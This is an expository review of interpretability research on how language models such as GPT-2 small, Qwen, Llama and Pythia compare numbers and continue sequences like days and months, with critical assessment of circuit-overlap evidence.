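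One-way transfer was thus the most common result. Hanna and colleagues report transfer only from the year sentence to other prompts. The enlarged circuit for rising lists contains the whole year circuit, so it would probably work on the year sentence too, but a circuit found from scratch on prices might not.

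## Do newer models compare numbers in the same way?

Hanna and colleagues ran all their transfer tests in GPT-2 small. If "greater than" is a basic operation that language models tend to learn, other models should also have something like the year circuit. The strongest evidence so far for a recurring mechanism comes from one family, Alibaba's Qwen models, and even that evidence is patchy.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They tested four Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the other. Every model answered at least 98% of 1,000 random questions correctly.

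For patching, the researchers put the larger number first in each clean prompt, so that the answer was "Yes", and swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompt. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a component can't stand out just because it responds to a particular number. But every question uses ">", so the answer is "Yes" exactly when the first number is larger. Patching therefore can't distinguish a component that compares numbers from one that only helps produce the word "Yes". Adding questions with "<" would have made that possible.

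### The circuit in Qwen2.5-3B

At the last position of the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the clean output of head 24.5 closed 37% of the gap between the corrupted and clean logits. Restoring head 24.7 closed 20%, and no other head closed more than about 7%. The same two heads had the largest effects for two-digit numbers (27% and 14%) and eight-digit numbers (47% and 29%).

The year circuit has only been shown to work on two digits. This result is a smaller step up in generality than it looks, because the first digits alone decide about eight in nine comparisons between random numbers of equal length. Patching the first digit of either number also had a visible effect at all three lengths.

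Bhardia and colleagues then used principal component analysis to plot the outputs of the two heads. "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups along the direction of greatest variation. Similar plots showed separation in the input to layer 25 but not in the input to layer 24. The researchers conclude that the two heads help create the "greater than" signal rather than just amplify an existing one. This evidence is suggestive, but a plot of two directions can miss information that lies along others.

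They also steered the model by adding the main direction to each head's output at various strengths. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" shifted roughly in proportion to the strength, and the answer often flipped. So the direction affects the answer, though it could represent "yes" rather than "greater than".

Path patching linked heads 24.5 and 24.7 to an earlier head, 20.12, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, on the same scale as the head scores. To follow the signal forward, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP neuron directly pushes the output towards "Yes" over "No". The neuron with the strongest push towards "Yes" is in layer 30 and gets its largest input from 24.5, while the one with the strongest push towards "No" is in layer 31 and gets its largest input from 24.7. The proposed circuit therefore starts at 20.12 and splits into a "Yes"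 branch through 24.5 and a "No" branch through 24.7.

The paper traces a route through the model but doesn't identify which component performs the central step, where the model computes that 1987 is greater than 1923. It also reports no test of how well the circuit performs on its own.

### The other five models

The table shows the two heads in each model with the highest patching scores on four-digit numbers. The last column shows whether "Yes" and "No" prompts already form separate groups in the input to the strongest head's layer.

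| Model | Strongest head | Second head | Already separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | Yes, partly from layer 18 |

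The Qwen models resemble one another. In each, the strongest head is 60 to 67% of the way through the layers, and the separation appears only after it. Bhardia and colleagues also say that the branching structure is the same in all four, but only the two smallest models provide much evidence for this. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 feeds both 17.1 and 17.11, with scores of 0.25 and 0.15, although the links from there to the "Yes" and "No" neurons are more spread out. In Qwen2.5-7B, no connection scores above about 0.06.

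In Qwen3-4B, none reaches 0.02, and the paper lists these connections for head 22.6 when its other results point to 22.5. The researchers may have traced the wrong head. (There is a similar slip for Qwen2.5-7B, whose strongest head is 18.5 in the text but 18.15 in the tables.)

For Llama and Gemma, the researchers conclude that the signal appears earlier and is spread over many heads. They therefore had no clear set of heads to trace and did no path patching or neuron analysis. Gemma's nearly equal head scores fit this description, but Llama's strongest head scores over two and a half times as much as the next, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that Llama is different comes from the plots, where the separation appears only two layers before the strongest head.

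Information that is visible in a layer may not be used there. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compared patching a number's size with patching a random direction. Patching the size had about four times the effect at layer 5, but only 1.2 times the effect at layer 23, where the representation of size was most clearly structured.

The Llama and Gemma models are also the two largest of the six and the only two that the paper labels as instruction-tuned, so the difference may not be due to family. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that both could contain a comparison circuit in a form their methods can't isolate, but maintain their conclusion against a universal circuit. They didn't find Qwen's circuit in the other two families, but that doesn't show that it is absent.

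### Giving other models the year prompt

We can't tell from this whether Qwen has a version of GPT-2's year circuit. The year prompt gives one number, and the model has to spread its probability over a range of larger ones. The yes/no question gives both numbers and requires one of two words, so raising the logits of 33 to 99, as GPT-2's late MLP blocks do for 1732, would not help. Qwen might have such a mechanism but not use it for the yes/no question. It might also use the same internal comparison for both tasks and convert the result into different outputs.

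Whether a single neuron can compare two numbers also depends on the form of the answer. No neuron in GPT-2 small can make the year comparison alone, but when there are only two possible answers, one neuron that is active whenever the first number is larger could be enough.

A fairer test is to give other models the year prompt itself. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) did this with three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its MLP parameters for each token. All three gave a valid later year as their top answer on 99.6% of 500 prompts.

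In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year, and replaced their outputs with averages. The share of valid top answers fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 1 in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE. Removing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The top answer is a crude measure when dozens of years are valid, so these results are weak evidence for three different mechanisms. Removing the heads also cut the average logit gap between later and earlier years by 2.0 in OLMo, from about 5.0, and by 2.3 in OLMoE, from about 4.8. The heads therefore matter in both models, but the gaps were just wide enough that most top answers stayed valid.

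Xu also argues that OLMoE relies mainly on heads that attend to the previous token, because removing eight of them lowered its score by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the year-attending heads. That difference is only seven prompts out of 500, and the two sets rank in the opposite order by logit gap, so from these numbers alone I would call it a tie.

The larger problem is that the experiment covers only attention heads, which don't make the comparison in GPT-2 small. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could therefore compare years in the same way even if their attention heads pass the year along differently.

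### Where Qwen2.5-7B makes the comparison

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the comparison itself in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example, followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

In one interchange intervention, the researchers took part of the model's internal state from a prompt with 99 and 61 and inserted it into a run with 12 and 61. The model answered 12, which is not the larger number in either pair. The transferred state must have carried something like "the first number is larger", which the model used to pick the first number in the current prompt. The percentages below are the share of 400 test cases in which the answer switched in this way.

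1. By layer 13, the model represents the size of each number along a single direction at that number's position. Transferring this part of the first number's state switched the answer in 94% of cases.
2. Head 14.14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The residual stream there then contains x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Transferring both distances switched the answer in 81% of cases when the prompts differed in the first number, and in 94% when they differed in the second.
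3. Six neurons in layer 14's MLP block respond to limited ranges of the two numbers or compare them within such a range. Six more in layer 15 combine these partial results into a comparison that works over the whole range. Holding all 12 fixed greatly weakened the effect of step 2.
4. The model stores the result along one direction in layer 15. Transferring it switched the answer in 100% of cases when the first number differed, but only 65% when the second did.

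The 94% in step 1 calls for some caution, because transferring the entire state from the same position, instead of one direction, switched the answer in at most 7% of cases. The researchers found the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to produce the desired change. They acknowledge that this method can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. The evidence for the second number's direction is stronger, because they derived it from variation in the model's activity, without training it to change the answer, and it still switched the answer in 79% of cases.

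They also don't claim that the mechanism is necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Their interventions used only pairs of numbers that were at least ten apart and began with different digits, so the results don't show how the model compares 61 and 64, although it gets such pairs right.

If this account is right, the model finishes the comparison by layer 15, at the position of the second number. The layer-18 head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B acts at the last position, so it may only move the result there. The apparent difference between Qwen and the other families could then be partly a difference in when the result reaches the end of the prompt. This is conjecture, because the two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model.

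The outline matches GPT-2 small: an attention head brings over a number, and several MLP neurons each do part of the comparison. Some of this resemblance is unavoidable because only attention heads can move information between positions. Showing that model families share more than this outline would require using the same prompts and the same neuron-level analysis on several of them.

### Numbers with units

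Everyday comparisons often involve more than bare numbers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. With logarithms to base 10, 110 cm against 1.2 m gives 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

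If a model converted both quantities to a common unit, its preference should depend mainly on the margin. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the margin explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two simpler facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For close comparisons (margins between −0.2 and 0.2), the margin explained 2% and the two simpler facts explained 76%. The model's mistakes on close comparisons are therefore fairly predictable from those two facts.

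In an interchange intervention, the researchers took the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another, and inserted both into a third. The model's answer matched the prediction in 88 to 94% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Interventions on the two converted quantities did worse. The researchers calculated the predicted answer by adding the two differences exactly, so the experiment supports a separation between numbers and units but provides little evidence about how roughly the model combines them.

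A general "larger than" mechanism could still compare the numbers while the model handles units separately. Nobody has checked whether the neurons that compare bare numbers also compare numbers with units. Sasaki and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Qwen3 and Olmo 3, the clearest agreement between model families in these studies. But they looked for it in 512-dimensional subspaces for each difference and didn't trace the heads or neurons involved, so the two families may track the same quantities using quite different components.

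## Do numbers, number words and months share the same parts?

The comparison studies so far have all used digits. Researchers have tested number words, months and days mainly on a related task, succession, which means giving the next item in an ordered sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday or 33 after 32. Succession depends on the same order as "later than" comparisons, though the two tasks differ. Two parts of the year circuit, head 9.1 and MLP 9, are also involved in succession.

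### From Monday to Tuesday

In a 2023 forum report, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". The model gets all seven days right. When the researchers applied the logit lens to every head, only head 9.1 ranked the correct day above the other six on all seven prompts. Another head, 10.3, mostly copies the current day.

They then cut the model down to MLP 0, heads 9.1 and 10.3, and MLP 9, and forced the two heads to attend to the day. This reduced model got all seven days right. Without MLP 9, it got two wrong, one because the current day still scored too high. MLP 9 shifts the scores from the current day to the next one, which the researchers call "decopying".

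The researchers had chosen these parts using days alone, yet the same set-up got 11 of the 12 months right, and its only error was giving "Aug" instead of "August". For numbers, head 9.1 didn't need head 10.3 or MLP 9. The reduced model gave the next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, on a prompt that the full GPT-2 small handles badly. This is good evidence about what head 9.1 can do, but weaker evidence about what the model uses it for, because the researchers chose where the head attended.

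### A test that needs no prompt

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned this finding into a test for heads in any model. If a head attends to a single token, a fixed matrix, called the output-value or OV matrix, determines what it writes. The researchers can therefore calculate its effect on the answer without running a sentence through the model:

logits = W_U × W_OV × MLP0(W_E × t)

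Here W_E turns the token t into a vector, MLP0 is the first MLP block, W_OV is the head's matrix, and W_U turns the result into logits. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and a head is a successor head if its score is above one half.

The test covers eight kinds of sequence: numbers up to 200, number words up to "twenty", the words "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. Days and months wrap around, so "Sunday" must be followed by "Monday". The researchers found successor heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Some models, including GPT-2 Large, don't have one. In Pythia-1.4B, which they studied most closely, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

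A high score doesn't guarantee that a head handles every kind of sequence. If spelling variants are ignored, plain numbers make up 200 of the 294 tokens, and a head could pass the cutoff on numbers alone. "Tuesday" also has to score higher than only the six other days, not the whole vocabulary. A test on Roman numerals is more informative because the researchers left them out of the original eight kinds of sequence. Many models scored well on them, including all the Pythia models tested, but the original Llama 7B did not.

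### Why February has a last digit

To find out how one head can increment so many kinds of token, Gould and colleagues examined its input with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that matters most for incrementing "3" is often also the most important for "13" and "23". On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared their most important feature. The researchers selected one such feature for each digit, f₀ to f₉.

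They also trained a linear probe, a simple readout, to recover the last digit from number tokens. It gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, including "February" and "twelve", for which the right digit is 2. Probes based on the natural length of a cycle did worse. A probe for the remainder after division by 12 was right for 8 months, compared with 10 for the last-digit probe. A probe for the remainder after division by 7 got no days right, compared with 4 for the last-digit probe.

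To test whether the successor head uses this information, the researchers edited the features and checked how the head's output changed. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted f₅, added f₇, and passed the result through the head. If these features carry the position, the head should now favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They didn't work for days or letters.

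Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. The head gives higher logits to members after the successor than to members before it, which the researchers call a "greater-than bias", and the edits were too weak to overcome this. For numbers in the twenties, two thirds of these edits gave an answer that was ten too high. The last-digit features don't show the bias, so the head must also use some other information about size.

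In another experiment, the researchers learned to split a token's vector into its position in a sequence and the kind of sequence it belongs to. Combining the position of "III" with the kind of "January" gave a vector that decodes to "March". This worked on every held-out pair from the eight sequences. It also worked on Roman numerals, excluding I, V and X, which could also be letters. But when they passed the combined vectors through the successor head, accuracy fell to 90% on the held-out pairs and 12.5% on Roman numerals. Numbers and months share a position component that can be decoded, but the head's output also depends on information that this split doesn't separate cleanly.

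### Three versions of the same prompt

A head that increments isolated tokens still has to receive the right token. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez traced how this happens in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt lists people "born in 2", "born in 3", "born in 4" and "born in 5", then stops after one more "born in". The versions for number words and months replace only the numbers. All three tasks cover the same positions, 1 to 12. Each task had 1,536 prompts, all of which the model already answered correctly.

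The researchers scored the model by the logit of the next member of the sequence minus the logit of the last member shown. Starting from the full model, they removed one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output on prompts with scrambled sequences. If the score fell below 80% of the full model's, they put the component back. They repeated this until they could remove nothing more.

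All three circuits share eight heads, including 9.1, 6.1 and 7.11. Hanna and colleagues had to add the last two to the year circuit for rising lists. The table gives the share of the score lost when the researchers removed one of the five most important heads, first from the circuit and then from the full model.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44%, 5% | 79%, 92% | 52%, 30% |
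| 1.5 | 28%, 14% | 19%, 38% | Not in circuit, 13% |
| 4.4 | 33%, 13% | 34%, 52% | 73%, 54% |
| 7.11 | 42%, 47% | 45%, 62% | 45%, 47% |
| 9.1 | 35%, 9% | 28%, 30% | 43%, 44% |

Head 7.11 is the only one whose removal lowers performance by at least 40% in every case. Removing head 9.1 from the full model lowers performance by 44% on months but only 9% on numerals, probably because other parts can take over for numerals. The same head can therefore belong to all three circuits without being equally necessary for the three tasks.

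Lan, Torr and Barez propose that the parts divide the work as follows:

1. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 detect members of a sequence. Given months in order and numbers in random order, 1.5 linked months with months and numbers with numbers, while 4.4 linked only the months.
2. Head 7.11 carries the result to the end of the prompt, with most of its attention on the latest members.
3. Head 9.1 attends to the last member and raises the logit of the next one.
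4. MLP 9 does most of the work of producing the answer.

Head 0.1 responds to repeated tokens of any kind, and these prompts repeat "born in" every few words, so the researchers don't consider it specific to sequences. The first two steps rest mainly on attention patterns, which show where a head gets its information but not what it does with it. Step 2 does include an explanation for the rising lists, which is that head 7.11 may help the model select the most recent number.

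For step 3, the researchers used a stricter version of the output-value test, in which the next member must be among the head's top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. Head 9.1 passed for 87% of numerals and 91% of number words, compared with an average of about 3% for all heads. It didn't output months at all. Given "February", it favoured "third", and it scored 31% for giving the next rank after a month. Gould, Ho and colleagues had found that 9.1 usually ranks the next month above the other months. Both findings can hold if words like "third" score higher than any month. Head 9.1 may therefore supply the next position in the order, while another part of the model turns that position into the name of a month.

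### Running each circuit on the other tasks

Lan, Torr and Barez also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model ablated. For comparison, they included the circuit for choosing between names. The percentages are shares of the full model's score.

| Circuit | Numerals task | Number-word task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
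| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Choosing between names | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The name circuit serves as a control. It has 26 heads and every MLP block, more than any of the sequence circuits, but it ranks the last member above the next one. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the sequence circuits transfer. The result also shows that MLP 9 can't continue a sequence without the right heads.

Transfer is again mostly one-way. Either number circuit is enough for months, but the months circuit retains less than half of the score on numerals and only a third on number words. The number-word circuit contains 13 of the 14 heads in the numerals circuit, so the model seems to need parts for words beyond those it uses for digits.

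A score of 114% means that the gap between the next month and the last one is wider in the numerals circuit than in the full model, not that the circuit is better at months. The score ignores all other tokens, so a circuit could score well by suppressing "April" without ranking "May" first.

### What does MLP 9 contribute?

According to the paper's appendix, removing MLP 9 from the full model lowers the score by 71% on numerals and by 84% on each of the other two tasks, although the main text gives a drop of more than 90%. Only MLP 0 has comparable effects, and the researchers think it prepares the tokens for all the later layers.

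According to the logit lens, the model's top token is usually the last member shown after layer 8 and the next member after layer 9. This happened in 99.7% of numeral prompts, 90.9% of number-word prompts and 97.3% of month prompts. But layer 9 contains both head 9.1 and MLP 9, which runs after the head, so readings taken once per layer can't separate their effects. Gould, Ho and colleagues took readings immediately before and after each MLP block in the days task and found that MLP 9 raised the probability of the correct day more than any other MLP block.

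Lan and his co-authors think that MLP 9 calculates the next member of the sequence, while the forum report describes it as lowering the current member's logit. The removal experiments fit both accounts, because either process would increase the difference between the two members' logits.

Several layers seem to contribute to predicting number words. For the prompt "six seven eight nine", the top token is "10" after layer 9 and becomes "ten" only after layer 11. The model may sometimes find the next number as a numeral and then convert it to a word, although this is only one example.

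### Llama 2 and the effect on arithmetic

In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the same researchers found three heads that are important for all three kinds of sequence. Head 5.25 detects sequence members in order, like head 4.4 in GPT-2 small. Head 20.17 resembles GPT-2 small's head 9.1, and removing it from the circuits lowers performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. The role of the third head, 16.0, is unclear. Most of the MLP blocks were necessary, so no single block stands out as MLP 9 does in GPT-2 small.

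The researchers then set all the heads in one circuit at a time to zero, roughly 80 to 90 heads, and tested the model on other prompts. The table shows how often this made a correct answer wrong, as a range across the three circuits. The last column gives the average for 50 random sets of 100 heads.

| Prompt | Circuit heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in steps of 1 | 96–100% | 3% |
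| Counting in steps of 2, 10 or 100 | 96–100% | 4–8% |
| Counting in steps of 3 | 100% | 28% |
| Two-digit addition | 98–100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 92–96% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 46–92% | 16% |
| One-digit subtraction | 46–74% | 12% |

These results don't establish Lan, Torr and Barez's conclusion that sequence continuation shares circuits with addition and subtraction. Their search kept heads whose removal hurt performance, and most random heads matter little, so removing almost any set of important heads might do more damage than removing the random sets. The random sets also left out the 16 heads common to all three circuits. A fairer comparison would remove equally important heads from the same layers. More importantly, the experiments include no unrelated task, such as recalling capital cities or completing ordinary sentences. Setting over 80 heads to zero may damage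 those abilities just as badly.

After losing the months heads, the model still wrote a numbered list of month names when asked to list the months, but it repeated February and skipped from May to August.

A smaller experiment is more convincing. The researchers removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17, and asked questions such as which month comes nine months after August. The model got 37% of the 43 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, compared with an average of 13% when random sets of three heads were removed. For questions about dates, it got 24% of 41 wrong, compared with 9% for random sets. The wrong answers still had the right form. For example, the model gave the date 26 days after August 19th as September 12th instead of September 14th. This looks more like damage to the calculation than a general breakdown, although the effect is modest and the random heads were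 again not matched by layer.

### Months as numbers in Llama 3.1

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that numbers and months can share a mechanism, though for addition rather than comparison. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search on each task to find where the model combines its two inputs. In all four tasks, it combined them in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last position. Just before that block, they could swap the starting month or the number of months between prompts and get the predicted answer over 95% of the time. After the block, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could swap the result.

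Next they moved states between tasks. When they inserted the state from "6+8=" into a months prompt, they predicted that the model would answer February, because 14 is two more than 12. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks, and on months it did so about as often as it answers correctly without any intervention.

In the other direction, inserting the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes. The model never answered with a month. States for 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to September. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to compute an ordinary sum first and convert it into a month in later layers.

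The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP block. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among these 28. Each responds in a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, never 7 or 12. This agrees with the last-digit features in the older models.

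Months form a circle in Llama 3.1's internal state, much as years do in GPT-2 small. But at the position where the model works out the answer, the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. In both models, a clear plot of the order was a poor guide to how the model uses that order.

In 2024, Lan and his co-authors speculated that Llama 2 might convert months to numbers, add them, and convert the result back. They expected the addition itself to wrap around at 12, but Llama 3.1 adds first and then wraps the result. The newer study covers only one model and doesn't trace how the result is converted back to a month. It also doesn't test plain continuation, so we don't know whether the 28 neurons are active after "January, February, March". *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends number-style probes to weekdays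 and months and reports high accuracy in every model tested. But each weekday probe had only six examples to learn from, because there are only seven weekdays.

### "Next" and "later than"

Succession gives one answer, and comparison accepts a whole range of them.

| Starting point | Next | Later than |
|---|---|---|
| 32, among two-digit numbers | 33 | 33 to 99 |
| March | April | April to December |
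| December | January | None, or any month of the following year |

A model could in principle build "later than" from "next", because repeating "next" eventually reaches every later item. But it could also store the next item for each member of a sequence without being able to rank two members that are far apart. A mechanism that boosts every number after 32 equally would not help it choose 33 over later numbers. The two operations also differ in cyclic sequences. Every month has a next month, but whether January is later than December depends on where the count starts.

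Some evidence suggests that one head can contribute to both operations. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and selected the cases where its successor head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. In 43% of them the answer was a successor, and in 19% it was a later member of a sequence but not the next one. Another 24% were acronyms, so the head doesn't only handle ordered sequences. GPT-2 small's head 9.1 shows a similar mixture. Given "78" on its own, its top three tokens are 79, 80 and 81. All three would be valid endings for a year span that starts in 78, which may be why 9.1 is in the year circuit. However, the heads in that circuit mainly copy the start year, and the comparison happens in the MLP blocks.

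Direct comparisons between the two operations are less encouraging. Lan, Torr and Barez also looked at greater-than tasks, descending sequences and the alphabet. They reported a few shared parts but more differences, gave no figures, and left these tasks out of their main analysis.

Xu also tested succession in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, using days, months, numbers and words like "first". In each model, Xu picked five heads for succession and five for years. The two sets share two heads in Pythia, none in OLMo and one in OLMoE. Xu again chose heads by where they attend, which is a poor way to find successor heads. In OLMoE, removing the five succession heads lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, less than removing random heads from the same layers. The low overlap therefore doesn't rule out a shared part.

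Removing OLMoE's eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on succession and 6 points on years. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a sequence has only one valid answer. These heads supply information about position in the text, which both tasks could need even if they shared no operation on order.

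## How much overlap between two circuits counts as evidence?

In GPT-2 small, head 9.1 and MLP 9 belong to both the year circuit and the circuit for continuing sequences. Before we draw conclusions from this overlap, we need to know how much two circuits in the same model usually overlap.

### Comparing two circuits

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts in either:

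J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. When the circuits differ a lot in size, the index is low even if one lies wholly inside the other. Recall avoids this problem by measuring how much of one circuit the other contains:

recall of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Both measures compare lists of components, whereas cross-task sufficiency tests how well one task's circuit works on another task. Researchers find a circuit on task A, run task B with only that circuit receiving the true input, and measure how much of the model's performance on task B it recovers. Some then divide this by the recovery of task B's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the two circuits do equally well on task B.

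These measures can disagree, as two invented pairs of circuits show:

| Circuits | Jaccard index | Recall | Cross-task sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has 4 parts, all of them among B's 10 | 4/10 = 0.40 | A in B: 100%; B in A: 40% | B on task A: 95%; A on task B: 0% |
| A and B have 10 parts each and share 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 90% both ways | 0% both ways |

In the first pair, circuit A lacks six parts that task B needs. In the second, the circuits differ only in the head that brings forward the starting item, which is a year in one task and a month in the other. The nine shared parts could make the same comparison in both tasks, but neither circuit can supply the input for the other's task. Two circuits can therefore overlap heavily and still fail to transfer, even if they share an operation.

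### Could the year and sequence circuits overlap by chance?

Hanna and colleagues found seven heads for the year task: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* lists five important heads for continuing numerals, number words and months: 0.1, 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Only 9.1 is on both lists, so the Jaccard index is 1/(7 + 5 − 1) = 1/11, or 0.09. Neither paper includes the calculations that follow, which use only these lists.

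Suppose someone drew five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random. On average, 5 × 7/144 = 0.24 of them would be in the year circuit. The chance that none of them would be is

137/144 × 136/143 × 135/142 × 134/141 × 133/140 = 0.78

which leaves a chance of about 22% of at least one shared head, or about 25% if the year circuit has eight heads. Restricting the draw to heads in the same layers makes the match slightly less likely. Each circuit has one head in layer 7 and one in layer 9, and they have no other layers in common. With 12 heads per layer, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (11/12)², or 16%.

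Sharing MLP 9 adds only limited evidence. The year circuit contains 4 of the model's 12 MLP blocks, so a block picked at random has a one in three chance of being in it. If the two draws were independent, the chance of sharing both a head and the block would be about 7%. That would make the overlap mildly interesting, but random draws don't account for parts that matter for almost every task.

The result also depends on where researchers draw the boundary of a circuit:

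| Heads compared | Shared heads | Jaccard index | Number expected by chance | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year circuit (7) and sequence heads (5) | 9.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Year circuit traced back to the input (10) and sequence heads (5) | 0.1, 9.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Rising-list circuit (9) and sequence heads (5) | 7.11, 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 3% |
| Year circuit (7) and name circuit (26) | 5.5, 6.9 | 0.06 | 1.26 | 37% |

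Anyone who tries several boundaries has a good chance of finding one that gives a small number, so the 3% and 4% are less impressive than they look beside the 22%. The extra matches, heads 0.1 and 7.11, may also have more to do with repetition and lists than with order. Using a larger sequence circuit would raise the figure. A random set of 14 heads, the size of the full numerals circuit, would share at least one head with the year circuit 52% of the time.

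The name circuit works as a control because choosing between two names has nothing to do with order. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) re-examined this circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they include heads 5.5 and 6.9 in it. By this count, the year and name circuits share those two heads, one more than the year circuit shares with the sequence heads, although Merullo and colleagues described the year and name circuits as having essentially no heads in common.

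This may be because heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. In the year prompt, the final "17" repeats the "17" of "1732", which was followed by "32". The two heads may therefore find the start year by matching the century, without helping to compare the years.

The two studies also searched in different ways. The sequence researchers removed parts one at a time, which can discard a head because a backup takes over. The path patching that Hanna and colleagues used might have kept the same head. Search methods often find different circuits even for a single task, so the low overlap isn't good evidence against a shared comparison mechanism either.

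### Different wordings of one task

If the same task always produced the same circuit, the natural standard for a high overlap would be 1. In practice it is much lower. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of one task, each circuit consisting of the 5% of connections with the highest estimated importance. The average Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Their other results help to put these numbers on a scale:

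| Circuits compared | Jaccard index of connections |
|---|---|
| Two random sets, each with 5% of the connections | 0.026 |
| Addition, and remembering which object is in which box (Llama 3.1 8B) | At least 0.16 |
| Two variants of a task where neither circuit transfers | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| Two variants of a task, averages | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Two separate halves of the prompts for one variant | 0.58 |

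The index expected by chance depends on circuit size. If two randomly chosen sets each contain a share p of the connections, their expected index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 for p = 5%.

The figure for addition and boxes is a lower bound calculated from another of their experiments, which found one circuit for a mixture of the two tasks. Of that circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits. All three circuits were the same size, so the two single-task circuits have an index of at least 0.28/(2 − 0.28) = 0.16. Neither circuit works on the other's task, with recoveries of −17% and 12%, but they overlap at least six times as much as random sets. More overlap than random sets is therefore weak evidence that two circuits can do each other's tasks.

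Even two samples of the same kind of prompt give an index of only 0.58. Searching with half the prompts is noisier, which may lower this figure, but an index of 0.5 between two different tasks would still be about as high as anyone could expect.

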